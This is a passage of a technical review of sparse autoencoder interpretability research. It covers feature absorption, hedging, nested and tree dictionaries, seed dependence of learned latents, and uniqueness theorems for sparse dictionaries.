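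Bushnaq conceded that the layer can't combine a rabbit with arbitrary numerical values for all its attributes. For example, a cute rabbit will register as cuter than cuteness alone, because the rabbit's own weight on cuteness adds to the total. The objection therefore shows a limit on what such a layer can represent, but it doesn't contradict any of the premises. chanind also suggested how training could produce such a layer. If pink elephants never appear in the training data, a circuit can read "elephant plus grey" in place of "elephant" without making a mistake that training would correct.

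The critic who called the list of attributes a faithful account also considered what happens when the model learns something new about animals, such as whether their names score well in Scrabble. Fine-tuning might add a Scrabble attribute to the subspace. Existing circuits, such as one that stores elephants' supposed fear of mice, would still read the old combination of attributes, while new circuits would read one that includes the Scrabble score. A tool that labelled both combinations "elephant" would be wrong. If the elephant had its own direction, separate from its attributes, the old and new circuits would at least both read that direction.

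Bushnaq accepted the warning and said a good tool should show two related but distinct features. He thought the same thing could happen in any model, because fine-tuning can shift a feature's direction while older circuits keep reading the old one. The critic is right to question whether a feature is the same before and after training. But double counting occurs within a single network with fixed weights, so the Scrabble case doesn't apply to it.

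### Giving each animal a label

Bushnaq also revised the example to answer the objection that the animals have no directions of their own. The subspace now has a hundred dimensions. Fifty carry the attributes, and each animal also has a random direction, its label, in the other fifty. Bushnaq expected "basically the same issues" but wrote that he should double-check. He later added that he still believed this, but he gave no calculation.

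The problem becomes milder in the bear example. Suppose the label and the attributes contribute equally, so that the bear direction is (0.57, 0.42, 0.71), with components along size, furriness and the bear's label. The read-out values for bear, size and furriness are 1, 0.57 and 0.42. Using them as coefficients still counts the attribute part twice, but counts the label part only once.

But a dictionary can now contain the label in place of the whole bear direction. Coefficients of 0.71 for the label, 0.57 for size and 0.42 for furriness rebuild the vector exactly. The two attribute coefficients equal their read-out values, and the label coefficient differs from the bear's value only by a fixed scale factor.

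Whether this dictionary is right depends on what the animal circuits read. If they read only the labels, all the coefficients match and the critics are right. If they read the whole bear direction, the coefficient matches for an ordinary bear but not for an unusually large one, because the extra size raises the value the circuits read without changing the label coefficient. Training could favour either arrangement. With random directions, reading the whole animal direction reduces interference from other animals from about 0.14 to about 0.10, but reading only the label avoids interference from the attributes.

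An SAE would probably not find the labels in either case, because describing an elephant by its label and attributes takes 51 active latents, while using the whole elephant direction takes one.

### The shortest description of each input

Another suggestion was to keep animals and attributes in one dictionary and use the shortest description of each input. An ordinary rabbit would need only the rabbit latent. Adding a little extra cuteness to that latent would describe an especially cute rabbit more simply than a mixture of many animals or many attributes would.

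A joint dictionary can be useful, but its coefficients don't recover the values that circuits read. Suppose the size direction is (1, 0), the bear direction is (0.8, 0.6), and an unusually large bear has the activation vector (1, 0.6). The description with the smallest L1 norm is the bear plus 0.2 of size, so the size latent's coefficient is 0.2, while the size circuit reads 1.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, distinguish three things that a short description could cover. Sparse dictionary methods search for short descriptions of a network's activations, while their own weight-decomposition method searches for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. The researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and they regard the length of the parameter description as only a proxy for the length of that one.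 For the bear, the shortest description of the activation vector leaves out size, even though part of the computation depends on it.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

The animal example is one case of a broader concern about studying activations in isolation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations explain statistical patterns in a layer's activation vectors, and one way to find them is to look for the shortest description of those vectors. Features of the model are the variables that the model's computations use. The researchers suggest finding them by looking for the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole model, with the fewest edges. They argue that methods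 such as SAEs are likely to find features of the activations.

One reason is that activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. An SAE could learn latents for different segments of the curve, and they would look meaningful even though no later computation uses the curve. If the model does use the curve, an SAE might still divide it into 500 segments when later layers read it along 100 directions, with more detail where it matters for their computations. The researchers reported that SAEs trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small learn latents for segments of a curve that encodes each token's position in the text. The activations alone don't show whether later layers divide this curve the same way.

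Computation can also produce patterns that nothing uses. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of their outputs. The outputs may also vary along the nine directions perpendicular to those weights, but this variation doesn't affect the result. Training an SAE on the ten outputs does nothing to favor the one direction that matters. The researchers imagined a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each and a great deal of overlap. Many latents would then seem related to a particular task without quite making sense, and their connections to the next layer would be very complicated.

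A commenter noted that gradients reveal the right direction in the ten-neuron version, because the gradient of the model's error with respect to the neurons' outputs is always a multiple of the next layer's weights. Gradients contain information about later computation, so this supports the researchers' view that activations alone are not enough.

These are thought experiments, apart from the observation about GPT-2. Heap, Lawson and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had another language model write explanations for 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then tested how well the explanations predicted where the latents were active. In the larger models,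 the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores were close to chance in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

An SAE can therefore produce latents that are easy to explain even when the network has learned nothing, so good explanation scores are weak evidence that a latent is a feature of the model. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may have a sparse structure that random layers preserve or even amplify. They also found that latents in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly remained tied to one or a few. The experiment doesn't show that the latents found in trained models are unused.

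### How strong is the case against activations?

In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of its authors agreed that its argument was not a "knockdown" one and said the title was tentative for that reason. Several commenters still thought the title was too strong. One pointed out that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, so they are a good place to start. Another argued that an SAE may find the right concepts but divide them up differently from the model. In that case, researchers could still learn which concepts the model represents, and could work out the model's divisions from later layers.

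The author replied that this defence would apply equally to individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error, and that working out the model's features from later computations was what the decomposition was supposed to do. This reply is convincing if the goal is to explain circuits, but the commenter has the better argument if the goal is to find out what an input is about. A bear latent tells a researcher that the input mentions a bear, even if the dictionary gives the wrong value for its size.

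Some commenters proposed using interventions to separate the two kinds of features. If changing a supposed feature has no effect on the output, the model probably doesn't use it. This test would help with the unused curve but less with the bear, because subtracting the bear direction from the activation vector also reduces the size reading from 0.8 to zero. The bear latent would therefore appear to drive a circuit that reads only size. One reply similarly argued that a direction close enough to a true feature would also pass the test.

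One commenter also argued that researchers can't tell from weights alone whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. To find out, they have to look at data and at how the model responds to it. Data alone isn't enough either. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a label based on the texts that activate a latent describes where the latent appears, but not what changes in the model's computation when someone suppresses it.

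It is still unclear how often real models contain overlapping sets of features like the animals and attributes. Bushnaq guessed that they are very common, because a language model has many circuits and he saw little reason for them all to use the same set of directions. He gave no measurements. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether SAEs recover features that the network uses or impose coordinates that make the activations easier to describe. Classical results guarantee that there is essentially one correct dictionary if the feature values are exactly sparse and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Features in real networks violate these conditions because they tend to occur together, and an animal always occurs with its attributes.

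Another commenter on the Apollo Research post suggested that an activation vector is probably better treated as something that circuits measure along many read-out directions than as a sum of feature directions. The bear's values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 are then three correct measurements of one vector, and they need not add up to it. However, SAE training depends on the sum, because it works by reducing the reconstruction error. Without that error, researchers need another way to find the read-out directions, such as examining the weights or gradients of later layers.

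## What do trained autoencoders do with overlapping features?

In the bear example, no sparse dictionary could give every feature the coefficient that its circuit reads. Even when such a dictionary exists, training can fail to find it. If features tend to occur together, a dictionary with the wrong coefficients can be sparser than the right one and reconstruct the activation vectors just as well.

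### Colours and shapes

Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Each colour and each shape has its own direction of length one, perpendicular to all the others, so the activation vector for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction.

A dictionary with latents for blue, red, square and circle reconstructs this vector with two active latents, each with a coefficient of 1, which is also the value the later layers read. A dictionary with one latent for each kind of object needs only one active latent, with a coefficient of √2. This reduces the L1 norm from 2 to about 1.41 and L0 from 2 to 1, so both kinds of sparsity pressure favour the second dictionary.

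*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition. No coefficient in the composed dictionary equals the value of blue. A researcher can still recover that value by adding the contributions of the blue-square and blue-circle latents, but must first discover that both contain blue.

Wide dictionaries have more room for composition. Ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each latent represents a combination. Composed latents also resemble one another. The blue-square and blue-circle directions have a cosine of 0.5, while the directions of separate latents have a cosine of zero. Bussmann and colleagues therefore measure composition by taking each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and averaging over the dictionary.

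### Parents and children

Colours and shapes combine freely, but some features imply others. The word "short" always starts with S, so a "short" feature (the child) never occurs without a "starts with S" feature (the parent). Let their directions be a_c and a_p, and their values z_c and z_p. For any number λ,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

because the two terms containing λ cancel. The left side is the code we want. On the right side, the parent latent has the coefficient z_p + λz_c, and the child latent's decoder direction has changed to a_c − λa_p.

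Suppose both features have the value 1. With λ = −1, the parent's coefficient is zero and the child latent adds both directions by itself, which is called absorption. With λ = 0.5, the parent's coefficient is 1.5 and the child latent subtracts the extra 0.5. The reconstruction is exact in both cases. If the two directions are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), a circuit that reads along a_p receives 1 whatever λ is.

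The new child direction has length √(1 + λ²). Fixing decoder directions at length one therefore changes the child's coefficient from 1 to √(1 + λ²) and leaves the parent's coefficient the same.

| λ | Parent coefficient | Child coefficient | L1 norm | Active latents | Parent's read-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.62 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 | 1 |
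| −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

An L1 penalty is lowest at λ = −1. A TopK SAE also benefits from λ = −1, because absorption frees one of its k active latents. But every other λ in the table uses two latents and reconstructs the vector exactly, so the TopK loss is the same whether the parent coefficient is 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

When the parent feature occurs without the child, the parent's coefficient is 1 for every λ. An absorbed parent latent can therefore look like a good detector on most inputs, and a circuit graph would be missing the latent's edges only on inputs where the child also occurs.

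In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved that moving λ from 0 to −1 lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions, but the table shows that the result still holds when we do. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof only compares solutions within this family, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

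Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent was inactive whenever the child was present. A variant of the TopK SAE, trained on twelve features without an L1 penalty, showed the same pattern.

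The researchers then let the parent's strength vary. With the child present, parent values of 1, 0.9 and 0.75 gave parent latent coefficients of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. These are the true values minus 0.78, with negative results set to zero, which matches the identity with λ = −0.78. In another test, the child appeared without its parent 5 percent of the time. With full absorption, the child latent would add the parent to the reconstruction even when the parent was absent, and the parent latent couldn't subtract it because coefficients can't be negative. The parent latent's coefficient was 0.67 when both features were present and 1 when the parent was alone.

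### First letters

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation vectors at the word's token. They chose the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe and compared how well the two detected words starting with that letter. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

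None of the SAEs matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases detected). SAEs with few active latents tended to have precise letter latents that missed many words. With many active latents, the letter latents caught more words but made more false detections.

One latent in layer 3 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But its coefficient was about five times as large as the S latent's usual one, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers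 had removed the probe direction from it.

This ablation is stronger evidence than the comparison of F1 scores, because it showed that the model's answer depended on the part of the vector that the "short" latent had absorbed.

To estimate how often absorption happens, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, with at least a slight component along the probe direction, had by far the largest ablation effect. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rates reached about 35% of the words the probe classified correctly. Rates rose with SAE width and sparsity. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on two other small models.

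The count leaves out parent latents that fire too weakly, so it probably understates the problem for anyone who needs accurate coefficients. But it depends on hand-set thresholds, and Shi and colleagues note that it has no estimate of false positives. It also covers only spelling, and only the layers before the model moves the letter information to the end of the prompt, at around layer 18.

Absorption has become a standard test for new SAE designs since these 2024 experiments. SAEBench, a public benchmark, includes a version of the test that checks whether other latents supply the probe direction when the main ones are inactive. According to Shi and colleagues, its developers compared seven designs and found that widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for all of them but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka SAE.

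### Splitting in wide dictionaries

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. This does little harm, because the two latents cover different tokens and a researcher can combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the tokens it should cover.

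Bussmann and colleagues saw such gaps form in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

Splitting doesn't show that the model makes the same distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the data are two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two latents over a wide range of sparsity penalties, even though two latents would seem to be the right description. A wide SAE can therefore divide a cloud into many pieces when the data contain no finer categories.

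### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but introduces a different error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. If an SAE has one latent for a parent feature and its child, it can reduce the squared error by mixing some of the child into the parent's direction, which they call hedging.

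In their simplest example, the parent is present on 25 percent of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The single latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. This nearly matches the calculated ratio of 0.24 that minimizes squared error for a latent that reads and writes along one direction without a bias. At that ratio, the latent's coefficient is 0.97 when the parent is alone and 1.20 when the child is present too. A circuit that reads the parent's direction receives 1 in both cases.

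Hedging thus makes the parent's coefficient too high when the child is present, while absorption makes it too low. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and raising the L1 penalty doesn't prevent it here because the child never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, and features that tend not to occur together mix with a negative sign. When the researchers gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered features that were merely correlated, but a strict parent–child pair would produce absorption instead.

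To measure hedging in language model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose some of what the new latents now represent. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but remained above zero at every width.

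A mixed latent isn't necessarily an error. Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated features, and that a mixed latent would then describe it correctly. Neither the toy examples nor the measurement rules this out for any particular latent.

### Does training reach the cheapest code?

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it pays to drop the children altogether. In their model, each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus a residual of length α that is perpendicular to everything else. Let k children be active, and let each active latent add w to the loss. One latent per child rebuilds the vector exactly and costs wk. A single parent latent costs w but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

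w > α²k/(k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. The threshold is 2α² for two active children and approaches α² as the number of active children grows. With one active child there is no threshold, and the child latent always replaces the general one, as the "short" latent did.

Separate latents for the parent and for each residual would give all the right coefficients. But that code needs k + 1 active latents, which is always more than a code with one latent per child needs. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on such data, the switch between the other two codes happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the residuals.

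These comparisons assume that training finds one of the tidy solutions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Without nesting, about eight features were active at a time. In other settings, some features were children of others, and in one of these every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. None of 200 trained SAEs recovered the full dictionary or contained a latent that merged two features. A fully absorbed child latent, which lies halfway between parent and child, would have counted as a merge.

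The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In most settings, the cosine between the typical feature and its closest latent was between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the training time changed almost nothing in the setting that had come closest to recovery. Another 3,300 runs with an ordinary training procedure also produced no recoveries or merges.

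These SAEs used a plain L1 penalty and none of the usual measures for reviving inactive latents, so other designs might do better. But the result limits how far the toy models of absorption apply. Chanin and colleagues' toy model had only four features in 50 dimensions. In a crowded layer, an SAE may fail to find the parent's direction, and then the toy models' account of how it divides the vector between parent and child wouldn't apply. Still, the first-letter experiments show that absorption happens in at least some language-model SAEs.

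### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Its training loss is the sum of five errors, which come from reconstructing the activation vector with only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set.

The parent–child identity shows why this helps. If the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child, it must approximate a_p + a_c by (1 + λ)a_p when both features are present. The squared error is λ² + 1, which is lowest at λ = 0. The nested loss therefore penalises absorption and pulls the parent's coefficient toward 1, which is also its read-out value.

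At 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the other SAE needed three, and it showed less composition. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activation vectors (70 percent versus 72 percent), and training took about 50 percent longer.

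The absorption rate mainly shows that the parent latents fire again. It barely tests whether their coefficients are right, because a latent that fires at 1.2 or 1.5 passes. Bussmann and colleagues' other benchmarks measure reconstruction, how well latents predict or isolate a concept, and how easy they are to explain. None compares a coefficient with the value a later layer reads.

There is also a reason to expect errors, because training can tilt the parent's decoder direction toward the child, while the calculation with λ kept it fixed at a_p. The smallest dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. In the earlier example, a parent latent trained only on the innermost loss would have coefficients of 0.97 and 1.20. The losses of the larger dictionaries oppose this tilt.

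In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues use this opposition to cancel the two errors by giving the inner losses a smaller weight. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. But when the children occurred on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left slight hedging for the most common child and slight absorption for the rarest, so the parent's coefficient is slightly too high with the first and slightly too low with the second.

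On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. One of these scores measures whether ablating a few latents affects only the intended concept. Shi and colleagues describe a later audit that advised against using this score, partly because it can get worse as training proceeds. The improvements in splitting and in detecting concepts from single latents don't depend on that score.

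Nesting also doesn't guarantee that separate training runs find the same features, which partly motivates the method in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Trees of latents

A Matryoshka SAE separates general from specific latents but doesn't record which specific latent (child) belongs to which general one (parent). *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds these links into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent, and the SAE sets a child's coefficient to zero unless its parent's coefficient is positive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must reconstruct the vector without the lower ones. Training periodically moves inactive children to parents that need more children.

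Cao and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents. It showed about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and less than a TopK SAE, and it reconstructed the vectors better than either. An SAE based on matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than the TopK SAE. The tree's main drawback is that more latents stay permanently inactive than in other designs, even with the reassignment.

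The gate rules out full absorption, because a child can't fire while its parent is inactive. But a parent coefficient of 0.01 opens the gate just as a coefficient of 1 does. This mattered in a case Cao and colleagues found, where one latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and another on political words such as "Republican". By the usual test, the political latent was a child of the time latent, because the time latent was active whenever the political one was. The time latent was only weakly active, though, and the two had no meaningful connection.

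The size of the parent's coefficient therefore depends on the reconstruction losses. Cao and colleagues derive it for a single child concept, represented by a vector of length one. At the end of training, the parent's coefficient should be approximately

S_p − ½κS_c

where S_p and S_c are the inner products of the concept vector with the parent's and the child's decoder directions, and κ is the overlap between those two directions. S_p is the value that a circuit would receive if it read along the parent's decoder direction. In a trained Tree SAE the average size of κ was 0.044, so the coefficient should be close to that value.

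This is the closest either design comes to matching coefficients with read-out values, but the derivation covers only one child at a time. It also allows the parent's direction to become the child concept itself, an extreme form of hedging. A later circuit may not read along the parent's decoder direction either. Cao and colleagues checked their parent–child pairs against linear probes trained to detect when the child latent fires, so their results don't show which directions GPT-2's later layers read.

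## Is there one correct dictionary to find?

The remedies for absorption and hedging assume that a layer has a definite set of features for training to find. If only one dictionary were correct, its coefficients would be facts about the model, and independent training runs that found it would agree. In practice, independent runs often learn different dictionaries.

### Different seeds, different latents

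SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on activations from one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, over the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximise the average cosine between partners, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

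Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42 percent of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, also trained with different seeds but on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent. Agreement fell as dictionaries got wider and as TopK SAEs were allowed more active latents, but rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

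Small dictionaries can agree much better. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents, and 94 percent of the latents in one had a close match in the other. This test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder directions. Agreement can also be misleading if runs start from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, which may explain some of the agreement others had found between its layers.

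Some of the unshared latents had explanations that scored well, though their average score was lower. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to something unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would find meaningful.

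In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in an independent run. The stable latents accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But together they occupied subspaces that did reappear from run to run, which suggests that the runs learned the same subspaces and divided them along different axes.

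Differences between the dictionaries from two training runs can change the coefficients without changing what a circuit reads. Suppose one run learns four perpendicular directions, and another learns four in the same subspace, also perpendicular to each other. If each direction from the second run has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction from the first, no pair would count as a match. A vector that equals one of the first run's directions has coefficients of 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the first dictionary, but can have 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. A circuit that reads along that direction receives 1 in both cases.

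A correct dictionary could exist even though SAE training results depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute this dependence to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. Two runs might both have missed the same correct dictionary. But because results vary by seed, researchers need further evidence before treating the latents of a single run as the model's variables.

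### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer. Some of the added latents reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others increased it because the combined dictionary then counted the same part of the vector twice. The researchers avoided this by removing the smaller SAE's similar latents before adding the new ones.

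To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that represented scientists, Germany and famous people, among other things. Many of the parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs, so some latents in large dictionaries seem to be combinations of latents from small ones, like the blue-square latent in the earlier example. They concluded that the right dictionary size depends on the task, and that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units.

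The decomposition was only approximate. Shi and colleagues report that the meta-SAE, which had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each of 49,152 decoder directions, explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions. The other 45 percent could include a part specific to Einstein, much like the labels in Bushnaq's revised animal example. Shi and colleagues also note that they fitted the meta-SAE only to decoder weights and did not test it on activations or interventions. Their result shows that "Einstein" can be described as a combination, but later layers might still read the whole direction as one variable.

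### What each encoder can pick out

SAE designs also differ in which concepts a single latent can detect. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analyse the set of activation vectors that make a latent fire. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, this set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. If three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3, a half-space can isolate the strongest but not the middle one.

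In a TopK SAE, the ranking of the encoder outputs determines which latents fire. Ignoring biases, doubling the activation vector doubles all the outputs without changing their ranking, so which latents fire depends only on the vector's direction. Using TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. TopK also gives every input the same number of active latents, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. For example, some models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, while a simpler concept may need only one direction.

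Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and on activations from real models. SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. A new design called SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, found some of the missed concepts. They concluded that SAE designs aren't interchangeable and that none is likely to be best for every model.

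This is a strong argument against relying on one design to find everything a layer represents. It matters less for what a single neuron reads, because a ReLU neuron also fires only on one side of a flat boundary. If no such boundary separates a concept from the others, one neuron can't detect it either, though several together might.

### A theorem about uniqueness

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs differ but argue that a single correct dictionary could still exist. They assume additivity, with M possible feature directions of length one and nonnegative coefficients. Their theorem also requires three conditions:

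- At most K features are active on any input.
- The directions satisfy a *lower restricted isometry property*: for some fixed γ > 0, any combination of up to 2K directions has a length of at least γ times the length of its list of coefficients. Two different sparse lists therefore can't produce the same vector.
- The features are *rich*, so that every set of K features occurs with enough different combinations of values. More precisely, these combinations must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

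Suppose a competing dictionary also reproduces every vector exactly and satisfies the isometry property at its own level of sparsity. It has M′ directions and uses at most K′ at a time. Theorem 1 then says:

- K′ can't be smaller than K.
- If M′ = M and K′ = K, the two dictionaries are identical except for the order of their features.
- If M′ is smaller than M, then K′ is at least 2K.

A dictionary with even one direction fewer must therefore use at least twice as many directions on some input. The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries that are larger but no sparser, or less sparse but no smaller. Earlier uniqueness results compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

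The first two parts of the proof are geometric. Any K features span a K-dimensional subspace, and richness ensures that no finite number of smaller subspaces can cover the activation vectors in it. Some group of K′ competing directions must therefore span the whole subspace, which is impossible if K′ is less than K. If K′ = K, the features and the competing directions span the same subspace. When two groups of features share only one feature, their subspaces meet in a single line, and the subspaces of the matching groups of competing directions must meet in the same line. Both dictionaries therefore contain that direction. The factor of two needs a further argument about matchings in graphs.

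The colours and shapes in the previous section show why Theorem 1 requires richness. The composed dictionary was sparser than the one with separate colours and shapes. This is consistent with the theorem because blue and square always had strength 1, so their values lay on a single line and weren't rich. If an object could be strongly blue but only vaguely square, the blue-square latent alone could no longer reproduce its vector. Richness would also require every pair of features to occur together, including blue with red.

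Real features may often not meet this condition. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem the question of when an SAE with an L1 penalty recovers the true directions of correlated features, and when it merges features that occur together.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Real SAEs are probably smaller than the full set of features, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p_i be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all but the m most common features. Suppose an SAE with m latents has the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. It then recovers every feature for which

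p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on the size of either dictionary. Recovery means that some decoder direction is close to the feature's direction, and that some latent fires above a threshold on nearly the same inputs as the feature. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak for common distributions. If the probability of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features certain to be recovered grows only as √m, though SAEs recovered many more in the researchers' simulations. The theorem also requires that no feature always appear with another, so it doesn't cover hierarchies in which a child feature appears only when its parent does.

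A third theorem covers hierarchies in which each active parent comes with exactly one of its two children. If a family is common enough, a large enough SAE has separate latents for the parent and each child that fire on nearly the same inputs as those features. But the theorem doesn't guarantee their directions or exact coefficients. By the parent–child identity, the parent's coefficient can be z_p + λz_c for any λ ≥ 0. When both features have the value 1, a parent coefficient of 1.5 is as compatible with the theorem as 1.

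Negative values of λ, including the one that corresponds to absorption, are impossible here because the theorem allows the child to be stronger than the parent. If z_p is 0.2 and z_c is 1, absorption would require a parent coefficient of −0.8, and coefficients can't be negative. In the earlier absorption example, both values were always 1, so the parent coefficient never had to be negative.

### Tests on two embedding models

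Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The models were Google's Gemini Embedding 2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nemotron, with 4,096. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million text embeddings, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

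The first prediction was that features in small dictionaries would persist in larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of directions (Gemini) and 69.4 percent (Nemotron) had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. When the researchers compared latents by how strongly they fired across texts instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 percent. At the larger sizes, latents that fired often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

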